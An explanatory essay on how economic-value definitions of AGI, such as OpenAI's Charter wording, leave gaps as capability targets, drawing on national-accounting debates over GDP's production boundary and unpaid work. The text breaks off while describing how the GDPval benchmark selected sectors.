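# What economic-value definitions of general AI leave out of capability targets

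## What economic-value definitions of general AI say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at or above human level. Researchers and companies disagree about which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. One influential group of definitions, based on economic value, identifies AGI by the economically valuable work a system can do, or by the money or growth it produces. The best-known example is in the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says there that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

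The idea is older than the Charter. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test". A program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably measures progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes the test in its survey of AGI definitions.

Nilsson's test is one of several definitions that set the bar at replacing workers. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and matches expert performance, even on complex projects that last months. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that some forecasters set the threshold at more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, based on what is feasible rather than what firms have adopted. Economists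 sometimes go further. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models AGI as making it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with computing power.

Other definitions use a sum of money or a growth rate instead of a comparison with workers. METR lists $100 billion in profits, a figure from reports about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, and 10% growth in world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of the final goods and services that national accounts record as a country's production over a period). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a smaller version, the "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000.

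These forms of the definition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A company could earn $100 billion from a single popular product that replaces nobody, while a system able to do most office jobs could earn very little if rivals sold the same ability at cost. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system produces economic value only once someone uses it, and that legal, ethical or social obstacles may keep a technically able system out of use. The paper proposes that a definition test what a system could do, without requiring deployment.

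### Targets, their uses and how to audit one

A definition of general AI becomes a capability target, or a stated level of AI ability, once people test for it, forecast it or try to build it. Testers need tasks and a pass mark, forecasters need conditions for deciding later whether the event happened, and laboratories need a goal to guide how they allocate money and staff. A definition that suits one of these groups may suit another poorly. Aguilera Briones observes that forecasters benefit from definitions tied to measurable trends, while a regulator who wants an early trigger for protective measures can rationally tolerate false alarms that a public certifier of AGI cannot.

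An audit of an economic-value target has to examine both the wording of the definition and how it is used. The auditor first reads the definition closely and lists the choices it leaves open. Economists have argued for decades about what GDP should include, and their tests also apply to AI. The auditor uses these tests to check the benchmarks, forecast questions and laboratory goals that rest on the definition, estimates how much human activity falls outside them, and lists the abilities and harms that nobody is recording. Finally, the auditor writes a better target, or at least one that states its omissions.

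### The Charter phrase, word by word

The Charter's wording needs close reading because informed people have applied it to the same system and disagreed. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not, because people do useful cognitive things that the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Cotra added that phrases of this kind are easy to interpret in "massively different ways". The question arose again with a newer model in September 2026. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of Astra.

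One problem is that "highly autonomous" has no stated degree. On a loose reading, an agent qualifies if it finishes a day's assignment after one instruction and a person then reviews the result. A strict reading requires the system to find its own work, deal with exceptions and carry on for months without a supervisor. Both readings exclude a tool that doubles what people produce while they stay in charge, however much money it adds to the economy. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised programs that together cover the required work might also count, even though none of them is general.

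OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform" humans, which is a higher bar than "match", the verb in some rival definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the Charter with a definition from Microsoft's Suleyman, in which AGI can match human performance at all tasks. OpenAI's definition requires better performance, but on a narrower range of tasks. The Charter also doesn't specify which humans AGI must outperform. Morris and colleagues, who grade systems by percentiles of skilled adults, place OpenAI's threshold at their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile, although they think the 50th percentile is the best catch-all for many existing definitions. The Charter also leaves open how much time the humans get. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes stating the time limit, so that a "one-minute AGI" beats most experts who have a minute for each task, and longer limits make the test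 harder.

"Outperform" can also refer to cost. A system that keeps books exactly as well as the median bookkeeper at a tenth of the price outperforms the bookkeeper per dollar but only ties on quality. Even if a system is both better and cheaper, organisations may not switch to it. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) stresses that a task may be technically automatable before automating it is economically attractive, and attractive before organisations adopt it. A reader who takes "outperform" to mean "has replaced" will therefore date AGI later, perhaps by years, than one who takes it to mean "could do better in a trial".

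The word "most" makes the definition general. Musser gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The definition already excludes it because it needs a user, but "most" would also exclude an equally narrow machine that ran entirely by itself. In ordinary English "most" means more than half, which could be measured in tasks, occupations, hours, wages or sales, and these give different answers. Whatever the unit, a system could fail completely at a large minority of work, and the definition leaves open which work that is. A system that could do nothing in nursing, childcare or construction might still meet the definition.

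"Economically valuable" can cover work that somebody now pays for, work that somebody could pay another person to do, or anything that makes people better off. A meal cooked at home counts under the second and third readings but not the first. National accountants settle this question with a production boundary, a rule on which activities count as production, but the Charter has no such rule. If wages measure value, an hour of a surgeon's work also counts as much as many hours of a cleaner's, and the ratio varies by country and year.

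The word "work" in OpenAI's definition may or may not include physical work. Taken literally it does, since people earn a living by laying bricks. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is fairly weak evidence, since a company may shelve a line of research without dropping it from its long-run aim. METR's own definition avoids this ambiguity by specifying "non-physical" work. "Work" can also mean either whole jobs or the tasks that make them up. An AI that does nine-tenths of the tasks in every job may not be able to take over a single job if the remaining tenth always needs a person.

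### A worked example of "most"

The share of work that an AI does better than people can depend on whether work is measured by wages or by hours. In an invented economy, office work takes 30% of all working hours and earns 60% of wages. Manual work takes another 30% of hours and earns 40% of wages. Unpaid work, such as cooking and looking after children at home, takes the remaining 40% of hours and earns nothing. An AI that is better than people at all office work and at nothing else would outperform them at 60% of work measured by wages, but only 30% measured by hours.

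| Unit for "most" | Office work | Manual work | Unpaid work | Does the AI do "most"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60% | 40% | 0% | Yes |
| Paid hours | 50% | 50% | not counted | No, exactly half |
| All hours | 30% | 30% | 40% | No |

The AI is the same in every row. It meets the Charter's "most" if the auditor counts wages, is exactly at the threshold if the auditor counts paid hours, and falls well short if the auditor counts all hours. A household and factory robot that is better at manual and unpaid work, but useless in an office, would reverse this result. It would cover 70% of all hours but only 40% of wages, so it would not count as AGI by wages, even though it could take over more than twice as much human activity as the office system.

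The example shows that the Charter phrase can be true or false depending on the unit chosen. The shares are made up, so the example is not evidence of how large the effect is in a real economy. The choice of unit matters because wages, the easiest unit to find data for, give unpaid work a weight of zero.

### The moving target

AI also changes prices and wages, so a system can stop meeting the definition because of its own success. If the office AI in the example halves office pay and nothing else changes, office work earns 30 units and manual work earns 40. Office work then accounts for about 43% of total wages, so the AI no longer does "most" of the work by that measure.

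Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, bases a general objection on this mechanism. When a technology beats people at most valuable work, that work loses value, and most people stop doing it and find other valuable things to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have foreseen an economy with few farmers and many management consultants, financial controllers and software developers. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology will outperform people at work they invent in response to it. The definition is also relative to a time and a culture. A language model would have had little economic use in the distant past, because it could not sow fields, milk cows or build boats, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers.

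Farm machinery is the usual example. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that because agriculture made up 70% of work worldwide in the early 1900s, the Charter wording, if written then, would have described the internal combustion engine. This objection only partly works, because an engine needs a driver and so isn't "highly autonomous". But it does show that "most economically valuable work" is not enough on its own to distinguish a general machine from a narrow one that suits the dominant industry of its day.

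Togelius's objection is broader, but it generalizes from tools that could not learn new occupations. If a system could learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a person can, newly invented work would not protect people from automation for long. Restrepo's model makes roughly that assumption. In it, the economy automates all "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and people may keep some supplementary work that machines could also do. The target moved for past technologies, but whether it would move for this one depends on how general the system is, which the definition was supposed to measure.

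One practical response is to fix the date at which tasks are weighted by economic value, though two commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about this. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, prefers to weight tasks by their value after the economy has adjusted to AI. More than half the people of England once worked in agriculture, yet it would make no sense to credit farm machines with half of today's economic value. On this view, AGI exists when AI still performs more than 50% of valuable work after people have moved to new jobs, with income from AI above half of GDP and labour income far below that.

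The commenter robo replied that today's values are more informative. If someone in 1800 could ask the people of 2025 what share of their economy came from mechanised farming, they would hear a tiny number, as they would for top hats, and conclude that neither was important. Robo worried that if AI did all remote work almost for free while human manual labour stayed expensive, the adjusted weights would hide an enormous change. ParrotRobot replied that people in that world would not say they had AGI, because it still couldn't do most of what they did all day. ParrotRobot also objected to using today's weights, because fifty years of ordinary software could gradually automate half of current tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

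The choice between fixed and adjusted weights should depend on what the target is for. Weights from a named year suit a test or a forecast, since anyone can look them up and a machine that passes cannot later fail because it lowered the price of its own output. The forecasters who write "2025 economic roles" use weights of this kind. Adjusted weights suit a question about who will still earn a living, but nobody can apply them until the adjustment is over. The Charter does not name a year or include a rule for updating one.

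### What critics say about the value judgement

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that defining AGI by economically valuable work makes the normative assumption that other types of work are less valuable. In their view, every definition of AGI carries some judgement about what is worth building, because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health or well-being. They credit OpenAI's definition with being perhaps the most explicit about its values, and they object to people who present such choices as purely technical.

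The charge is a little too strong as a matter of logic. An examiner who sets a mathematics exam is not claiming that history is worthless, and a company can define a term by paid work without taking any view on the worth of parenting. The charge has more force when the definition is part of a mission, as it is in the Charter, because a goal directs effort and anything outside it needs support from elsewhere. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes this version of the argument. It uses the Charter to illustrate a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt goals without adequate scientific, engineering or social merit. The paper argues from the Charter's wording and from general work on research incentives. It names no decision at OpenAI that would have gone differently under another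 definition, so the omission's effect on research remains an inference.

Morris and colleagues make a narrower criticism that doesn't depend on a theory of value. They argue that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. Economic measures count these abilities indirectly, when creativity produces a film or emotional intelligence helps a chief executive, but Morris and colleagues leave open whether this captures the abilities' full range.

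The most systematic assessment comes from Aguilera Briones, who in June 2026 scored several kinds of AGI definition on their fitness to settle public disputes, with the Charter standing for the economic family. Each definition could get low, partial or high on five criteria. The Charter got "partial" on all five:

- For turning the definition into a test, because the measurement is possible in principle but enormous, and feasibility is hard to establish without deployment.
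- For generality, because the definition requires breadth but leaves the set of occupations to whoever applies it.
- For clarity about autonomy, because OpenAI named the property without a condition that anyone could verify.
- For its standard of comparison, because a worker in an occupation is a concrete benchmark but the percentile, cost and quality are open.
- For stability over time, because no versioned record governs how the list of occupations may change.

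That is a middling result. The everyday idea of a machine that beats people at most cognitive tasks did worse, with four lows and one partial, while definitions built on cognitive tests got three highs. Aguilera Briones chose the corpus, wrote the criteria and did the scoring alone, and says the scheme still needs independent raters, so the marks are one reader's reasoned opinion. The reasons for the marks are easier to check against the text, and they match the gaps found in a word-by-word reading. The paper's separate governance review adds that the definition was written by a company with a stake in it, that nobody is responsible for certifying when a system meets it, and that OpenAI can revise it internally without disclosing how.

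### The case for measuring by economic value

Much of the case for economic-value definitions survives these criticisms. The comparison is concrete, because a tester can put a system beside a paralegal or an accountant and look at what each produces without first settling what intelligence is or whether a machine has a mind. Morris and colleagues count it as a strength of the Charter's definition that it depends on what a system can do, not on how it does it. They also like that Suleyman's test emphasizes complex, multi-step tasks that people value in real life, which may be more informative about a system than many academic benchmarks. But they warn that an AI whose only aim is profit could be dangerous.

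Economic definitions can also use existing data, since governments publish employment and wages by occupation, and employers know what they pay for a given piece of work. Anyone who wanted to weight the tasks in an AI test by their importance to human life in general would have to create a scale from scratch and defend it. Wages are a crude scale, but they come from millions of transactions, and no AI company can set them to suit its own product.

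For some purposes, paid work is the right subject. A finance ministry planning unemployment insurance or retraining needs to know which jobs machines can do, how soon and at what cost, but not whether they can comfort a grieving friend. Aguilera Briones considers the strongest defence of economic-value definitions to be that AGI matters to society largely because of its effect on work, which a definition based on labour substitution measures directly. The reply in the same paper is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker because a machine is cheaper or handles more volume, even if the machine falls well short of human thought, and a system may match human thought in areas where there is no labour market. The definition therefore suits forecasts about jobs, but using it to measure intelligence requires further argument. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025)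 make the same distinction in *A Definition of AGI*, where they describe their own cognitive definition as being about human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI.

One defence of economic-value definitions accepts that general intelligence may not be a scientific concept. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. On her view, it is an outdated idea that refers to nothing real, now that researchers break intelligence down into many separate capabilities. The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) largely accepts this but argues that AGI still makes sense as a kind of product, much as "word processor" does. Processing words is not a natural category either. It involves many unrelated abilities, including some that typewriters already had and others that people are still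 paid to provide as writers. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors radically changed offices without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI in this sense would be a product that handles enough intellectual tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

This answers the charge that the term is incoherent, but the term is still imprecise. A word processor also took over a recognisable body of office labour, and nobody has listed the tasks in the larger package. Hiring also becomes the test of which tasks belong in that package, so unpaid work that people do for their families counts only if an auditor asks what it would cost to hire someone for it.

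## What GDP counts, what it misses, and the tests to borrow from it

National accountants had to decide how to treat unpaid family work long before anyone defined AGI. Their rules are in the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international manual governments follow when they calculate GDP. The manual first appeared more than seventy years ago, and the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) is its sixth version. The most useful part for an audit is the production boundary, because accountants assign a value only to activities inside it.

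### Two boundaries, one inside the other

The draft chapter on production in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024) describes a wide and a narrow production boundary. The wide, or "general", boundary includes any activity in which somebody uses labour, equipment and materials to make something that one person or organisation could supply to another. Cooking, cleaning and looking after children count as production under this definition, since many households hire people to do them. Sleeping and exercising to keep fit are excluded because nobody can hire someone else to do these for them.

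GDP uses the narrow boundary, which is the broad one minus nearly all the services that households provide for themselves. This exclusion groups some activities together in surprising ways.

| Activity | In GDP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant cooks a meal for a customer | Yes | The customer pays a price |
| A state school teaches a class | Yes | Accountants use the cost of the teaching |
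| A family grows vegetables and eats them | Yes | Goods count even if the household keeps them |
| A parent cooks the vegetables | No | It is a service for the household's own use |
| A paid cook does the same in the same kitchen | Yes | The cook's wages are the value of the service |
| A couple live in a house they own | Yes | Accountants estimate the rent |
| The couple repaint the bedroom | No | Small repairs are a household service |
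| A dealer sells heroin | Yes | There are willing buyers |
| A volunteer writes open-source software | No | Nobody pays the programmer |

Market output is the simplest to measure because it has a price. A state school usually charges its pupils nothing, so accountants value its output by adding up what the teaching costs, including salaries, materials and wear on the buildings. The UN Statistics Division calls this the sum of costs. Under this method, a school that learns to teach reading twice as well with the same staff and budget has the same measured output, unless statisticians adjust separately for quality.

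The line between goods and services inside the home is harder to defend. Households that brew beer, sew clothes, make furniture or gather firewood are producing goods, so this work belongs in GDP if there is enough of it to matter. According to the manual, this is because a family with a good harvest can decide afterwards to sell some of it, and a house with solar panels can send spare electricity to the grid. A service such as cooking dinner for the children can't be sold after it has been done. The distinction is real, but it depends on how closely an activity is connected to markets and has little to do with how much work it takes or how much people need it.

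### Why homeowners' rent counts and childcare does not

Housing is the main exception to the rule that GDP excludes services households produce for themselves. Accountants treat homeowners as if they rented their homes to themselves, and add an estimated rent to GDP. An estimated value for something that was never sold is called an imputation.

GDP includes an imputed rent for homes that owners live in, so that it doesn't change merely because owners become tenants. Without the imputation, if two neighbours with identical houses swapped homes and paid each other $12,000 a year in rent, GDP would rise by $24,000, although the same two households would still be living in the same two houses. The manual makes this argument on the scale of countries: the ratio of owners to tenants varies so much from place to place and over time that leaving out owners' housing would distort comparisons.

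But the same argument applies to childcare. GDP includes no imputed value for the care parents give their own children. If two parents who each stay at home with a toddler instead pay each other $20,000 a year to look after each other's child, GDP rises by $40,000. The share of childcare that families buy also varies between countries and has changed over time, so leaving out unpaid care distorts comparisons too.

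The manual gives several reasons for the different treatment. Household services have limited effects on the rest of the economy, they rarely have a suitable market price, and the decision to produce them neither influences economic policy nor responds to it. The point about prices is true but has become weaker. The 2008 manual called these services "extremely" difficult to value, while the new one says "relatively" but still refers to "extreme difficulty" in the next paragraph. The point about policy is weaker still, because a government that subsidises nurseries or pays for parental leave expects parents to change how much care they provide themselves.

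A better explanation is that rents are relatively easy to observe, some countries tax imputed rent, and accountants have always included it. The boundary therefore reflects convenience and habit as well as principle, and anyone who borrows it for another purpose takes on all three.

### Pigou's housekeeper, with numbers

The British economist Arthur Pigou called a country's total output the national dividend. Aldrich, in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, describes it as the practical tool in Pigou's approach to economic problems, which aimed at the greater good. But the dividend could shrink even when nobody was worse off. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1932) gave an example that critics of GDP still use, in which a man reduces the national dividend by marrying his housekeeper.

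Suppose an engineer produces $60,000 of output a year and pays a housekeeper $20,000. They marry, and the housekeeper keeps doing the same work unpaid. Later, the housekeeper takes an office job that pays $30,000. The couple now do half the old housework in the evenings and leave the rest undone.

| Situation | Market work outside the home | Paid housework | Unpaid housework, at the old wage | GDP | GDP plus unpaid housework |
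|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wedding | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| After the wedding | $60,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| After the office job | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

The wedding cuts GDP by a quarter, though the same person is still cooking the same meals. The office job then raises GDP by 50% but the broader total by only 25%, because some of the new output replaces housework that the couple have given up. Even the broader total overstates the gain, since it doesn't count the free evenings they have lost.

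The effect matters for whole countries when many people move from unpaid to paid work within a few decades. It would also distort an AI target that weights tasks by wages. A robot that could do all of this household's chores could do a quarter of the small economy's paid work before the wedding and none of it afterwards, even though the robot and the chores stayed the same.

### What the critics added

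According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette called for the first official estimates of US national income in 1932 because he thought federal spending could help end the Depression and wanted to know where to direct it. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the estimates, warned in the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) that readers could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income. They would also need to know how people shared the income and how hard and unpleasant the work of earning it was.

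Kuznets also said openly that he left out relatives' unpaid services, because he saw them as part of family life and not of "the specifically business life of the nation", in a passage quoted by the think tank Policy Research in Macroeconomics. The Conversable Economist blog post *What's the Value of US Household Production?* (2017) quotes him as saying that anyone interested in the country's total productivity, including housewives' services, could use his figures "only with some qualifications". The post explains the omission by saying that GDP requires a market transaction. This is too simple, since GDP also counts the housing that homeowners provide for themselves and the food that subsistence farmers grow to eat.

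Also in 1934, the American economist Margaret Reid published *Economics of Household Production*, which offered a way to distinguish unpaid work from other activities. Reid counted an activity as production if the household could pay someone else to do it. Economists now call this the third-person or third-party criterion. The draft chapter in the UN Statistics Division's *Measuring well-being* uses a recent version, which counts a service if a third person hired on the market could provide it without changing how useful it is to the household. Driving a child to school, walking the dog and paying the bills all count, as does planning a holiday if someone else could have planned it equally well, but sleeping and watching a film do not.

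Reid's criterion does not depend on whether people enjoy the work, so cooking a meal counts as production even for a keen cook. It also suits AI better than Reid could have known, because work that one person can hand to another is work that people might one day hand to a machine. Its weakness is that it requires an equal result, which is hard to apply where care cannot be separated from the person who gives it.

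Leaving out everything without a price soon caused problems for accountants outside industrial economies. *What is an economy?* describes how Phyllis Deane, a young researcher, estimated the incomes of mostly rural colonies in British central Africa during and after the Second World War. Her supervisors favoured excluding activities that involved no market exchange. Deane refused because people in a subsistence economy produce much of what they use without selling it.

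Marilyn Waring, a former member of New Zealand's parliament, took up the same problem in *If Women Counted* (1988). She compares Tendai, a girl in Zimbabwe who gets up at four in the morning to fetch water from a distant borehole and spends the day on chores, with Ben, an American serviceman who sits underground waiting for an order to fire a nuclear missile. By the economists' categories, Ben was working and Tendai was unoccupied. Under the current manual, supplying water is production of a good, so Tendai's trips to the borehole could now count, but her cooking and cleaning still would not.

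In *The Unproductive Housewife* (1991), Nancy Folbre traced how women who cared for their families went from being regarded as productive workers in 1800 to being listed in the census as "dependents" by 1900, alongside infants and the sick. She has also argued that raising children benefits people outside the family, because the children grow up to pay taxes that support everybody's old age. If she is right, even valuing a parent's time at a nanny's wage leaves out part of what the parent produces.

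In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to improve on US national product by adding values for leisure and unpaid work and subtracting items such as the disadvantages of city life. Their preferred measure grew by 1.1% a year per person between 1929 and 1965, against 1.7% for the conventional one. They concluded that growth had been real, though slower than the official figures suggested. But accountants had reason to distrust the estimate. The leisure and unpaid work it added came to more than all measured output, and the growth rate depended heavily on whether Nordhaus and Tobin assumed that an hour of leisure had become more valuable over time.

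Later critics mostly stopped looking for a single replacement for GDP. In 2009, a commission set up for the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that governments give more attention to household income, its distribution, unpaid work and the quality of life, and report separately on whether progress could last. It also objected to measuring health and education by what governments spend on them.

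Diane Coyle, whose most recent book on the subject is *The Measure of Progress* (2025), argues that digital technology has made the GDP framework fit the economy less well. People now book their own flights and do their own banking online, so work that travel agents and bank clerks once did for pay has moved into the household and out of GDP. The same thing happens in Pigou's example, where a man marries his housekeeper and her work is no longer counted. Coyle's suggested remedies include accounts of how people spend their time and of the assets a country will need in future.

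### The accountants' reply

The accountants' best answer is that GDP serves its purpose well. A finance ministry needs to know how much money people are earning and spending, because that determines tax revenue. A central bank needs to know whether spending is running ahead of what firms can supply. A parent's decision to cook more at home has little direct effect on either. The draft chapter in the UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability* states that the SNA does not present GDP growth as a preferred or even appropriate measure of welfare, and that leaving out household services does not imply they are unimportant.

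Large imputations could also hide the business cycle. Suppose GDP is 100 and accountants value unpaid household work at 40. In a recession GDP falls to 95, and people who have lost their jobs do more at home, which raises the value of unpaid work to 42. The combined total falls from 140 to 137, or about 2%, while GDP falls 5%. The smaller figure may be closer to what has happened to people's meals and clean clothes. But it would be a poor guide for a government whose tax receipts have fallen with GDP, and it is uncertain because the 42 is an estimate.

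Employment statistics raise a similar difficulty because they define an economically active person as someone who takes part in production inside the SNA boundary. The SNA's production chapter points out that if the boundary included household services, almost every adult would count as active and the figures would show no unemployment. Statisticians would have to return to the old boundary to find out who was looking for a job.

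These are good reasons to keep GDP narrow, but they do not justify using it for other purposes. The UN Statistics Division concedes in a draft that people widely treat GDP as an indicator of living standards, even though the statisticians who compile it routinely advise against this. Kuznets gave the same advice more than ninety years ago, in the first official US report. If a company adds a careful footnote to an AI target, readers will probably ignore it too.

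### Satellite accounts and the 2025 manual

Accountants have compromised by using satellite accounts, which are kept separate from GDP and measure activity it leaves out, in compatible units. The UN Statistics Division now prefers the terms "thematic" and "extended" accounts. GDP keeps its narrow boundary, and anyone who wants a wider measure can add the two together.

Accountants can value a home-cooked dinner for a satellite account in more than one way. The output approach starts with the price of a similar meal, perhaps $40 for a family takeaway, and subtracts $12 for ingredients and $3 for energy, leaving $25. The input approach multiplies the time by a wage, so one hour at a cook's pay of $16 gives $16, plus a small amount for the use of the kitchen. These prices are invented, but gaps like this are one reason accountants want the estimates outside GDP. A satellite account also reclassifies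 the ingredients as inputs to production and the refrigerator as an investment.

This settles the dispute over whether accountants can measure unpaid work, but not which number ministers and journalists look at. Household accounts depend mainly on time-use surveys, in which people record what they do during the day. Many countries run these surveys only occasionally, while GDP comes out every quarter.

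The 2025 manual left the main boundary unchanged. It encourages countries to compile extended accounts for unpaid household work, but its chapter on well-being makes none of them mandatory. The larger changes concern what to subtract. GDP is "gross" because it does not deduct the wear on machines and buildings during production, whereas net domestic product does. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), which managed the revision, treats the net figure as the conceptually preferred measure of growth, to be used alongside GDP. The new manual also treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production (Singh, 2025). A country that pumps out its oil will therefore show a smaller net product than under the old rules.

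Accountants did extend the boundary around assets to include data. The UN Statistics Division listed this among twelve proposals for conceptual change, and it was one of the four that affected gross or net domestic product. Firms rarely sell their internal data, so accountants usually have to estimate its value from the cost of producing it. They could value a parent's childcare in much the same way, and the UN Statistics Division recommends doing so in the extended accounts. Uncertain values therefore cannot be the only reason that GDP excludes this care. GDP's purpose matters more, and the people who compile and use GDP judged firms' data relevant to it.

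### The UN's search for measures beyond GDP

In a separate effort, the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025 to recommend a limited set of indicators that governments might use alongside GDP. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. Participants at a UN event in October 2025 had discussed 15 to 20, which suggests that it is hard to leave things out when the aim is to measure progress in general.

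The United Nations (2026) keeps a record of what has happened since. About half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators. When the group presented its report, delegations broadly welcomed it but worried about missing data and the cost of collecting more. Spain, which was then co-facilitating the talks between governments, asked for outside views in July and received more than 160 submissions.

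A paper sent to member states on 4 September 2026 summarised the areas of agreement, including that the indicators should complement GDP and build on existing statistical standards. Governments still disagree about headline numbers. Some want none, some want a few, and others want one composite index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

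The argument over whether to use a single summary number also comes up in AI. A dashboard shows where a country is doing badly but not how it is doing overall. Combining the measures into a single index requires somebody to choose their weights. Anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived needs an overall measure, so they have to choose weights too.

### Four questions for a capability target

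The long dispute over GDP leaves an auditor with four questions to ask about any capability target.

1. **Is the activity inside the boundary?** Targets rarely include a written rule, so the auditor has to work one out from the wording and then try awkward cases on it. A daughter caring for her father, a volunteer firefighter and a farmer who eats the whole crop are good ones to start with. The third-person criterion provides a wider boundary for comparison, and the activities that pass it but fall outside the target are the target's omissions.

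2. **What weight does it get?** An activity can be inside the boundary and still count for almost nothing. A charity's output is part of GDP, but accountants value it at cost, and volunteers cost nothing. A soup kitchen that relies on volunteers therefore has a measured output of little more than its ingredients and rent. In the same way, an AI test might include two nursing tasks among a thousand others, and a system could fail both without any visible effect on its score.

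3. **Does anyone measure quality, or only quantity or cost?** National accountants record a doctor's consultations and not the years of healthy life that patients gain from them. An AI target has the same gap if it counts how many lessons a system can deliver, or how cheaply, and nobody checks whether the pupils learned anything.

4. **Does anyone subtract losses?** If a factory pollutes a river, accountants add the factory's output to GDP and put no value on the damage, although some of it may show up elsewhere as lower rents or higher medical bills. An AI target has this fault if a system earns credit for every task it completes and loses none for the harm it does when it goes wrong.

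### Where the analogy fails

GDP measures a flow, meaning what a country produced in a particular quarter or year. A capability target usually concerns what a system could do, even if nobody uses it.

Because of this difference, much of the accountants' case for a narrow boundary doesn't apply to AI tests. Accountants leave home cooking out of GDP partly because they would have to put a price on it, and partly because including it could obscure the business cycle. A tester can find out whether a robot can cook dinner without pricing the meal or tracking the business cycle. Anyone who leaves household work out of an AI test needs a different reason, such as the cost of building a realistic kitchen or the danger of letting an unproven machine look after a child. Testers have to decide how much each task is worth only if they want to combine the results into one score.

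Combining abilities into one measure is also less natural than combining products into GDP. An economy has limited working hours, and prices give some indication of what people were willing to give up for each product. A system that learns accounting, however, need not become worse at translation, and no market sets a rate of exchange between the two. Wages can serve as weights, but whoever writes the target has to choose them and explain why.

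The question about losses changes most when applied to capabilities. Accountants could in principle estimate the damage production causes and deduct it, but a capability causes no damage until somebody uses it. The auditor therefore has to check how often the system makes serious mistakes in tests and what harmful things it can do.

Targets stated in money are an exception. A profit of $100 billion and 10% growth in world GDP are both flows, so the old criticisms of GDP apply to them almost unchanged. If an AI company took over the world's unpaid childcare and charged for it, its profit and world GDP could both rise even if children received no more care than before.

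## Checking which work a benchmark selects and drops

The Charter does not list the tasks behind "economically valuable work", so anyone testing an AI against the phrase has to choose some. The best-known set of such tasks is OpenAI's own GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) released in September 2025 that compares AI models with experienced professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public as a "gold subset", and the headline results come from these.

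Patwardhan and colleagues wanted early evidence of AI's economic effects. Figures on adoption and growth arrive late because new technologies can take years or decades to spread, as electricity and computers did. A test can show what a model can do before firms use it. OpenAI adds in its announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), that it wanted to report openly on how AI could help people, and that the benchmark's name refers to GDP because GDP was the starting point for choosing tasks.

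The announcement opens with OpenAI's mission, but neither the announcement nor the paper presents GDPval as a test of the Charter's definition. GDPval and the Charter both use the words "economically valuable", which makes a connection plausible, but the connection is an inference. Treating a GDPval score as a measure of the distance to AGI goes beyond what OpenAI claimed.

An auditor can treat GDPval's task selection as its production boundary, because it determines which work the benchmark counts. GDPval selected sectors of the economy, then occupations, then tasks, and each stage excluded different work.

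### Sectors above 5% of GDP

Patwardhan and colleagues kept the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The pay totals below add up the paper's figures for the occupations they later chose from each sector.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Total pay of chosen occupations | Chosen occupation with the lowest total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | Concierges, $1.8 billion |
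| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | Recreation workers, $11.5 billion |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | Mechanical engineers, $31.6 billion |
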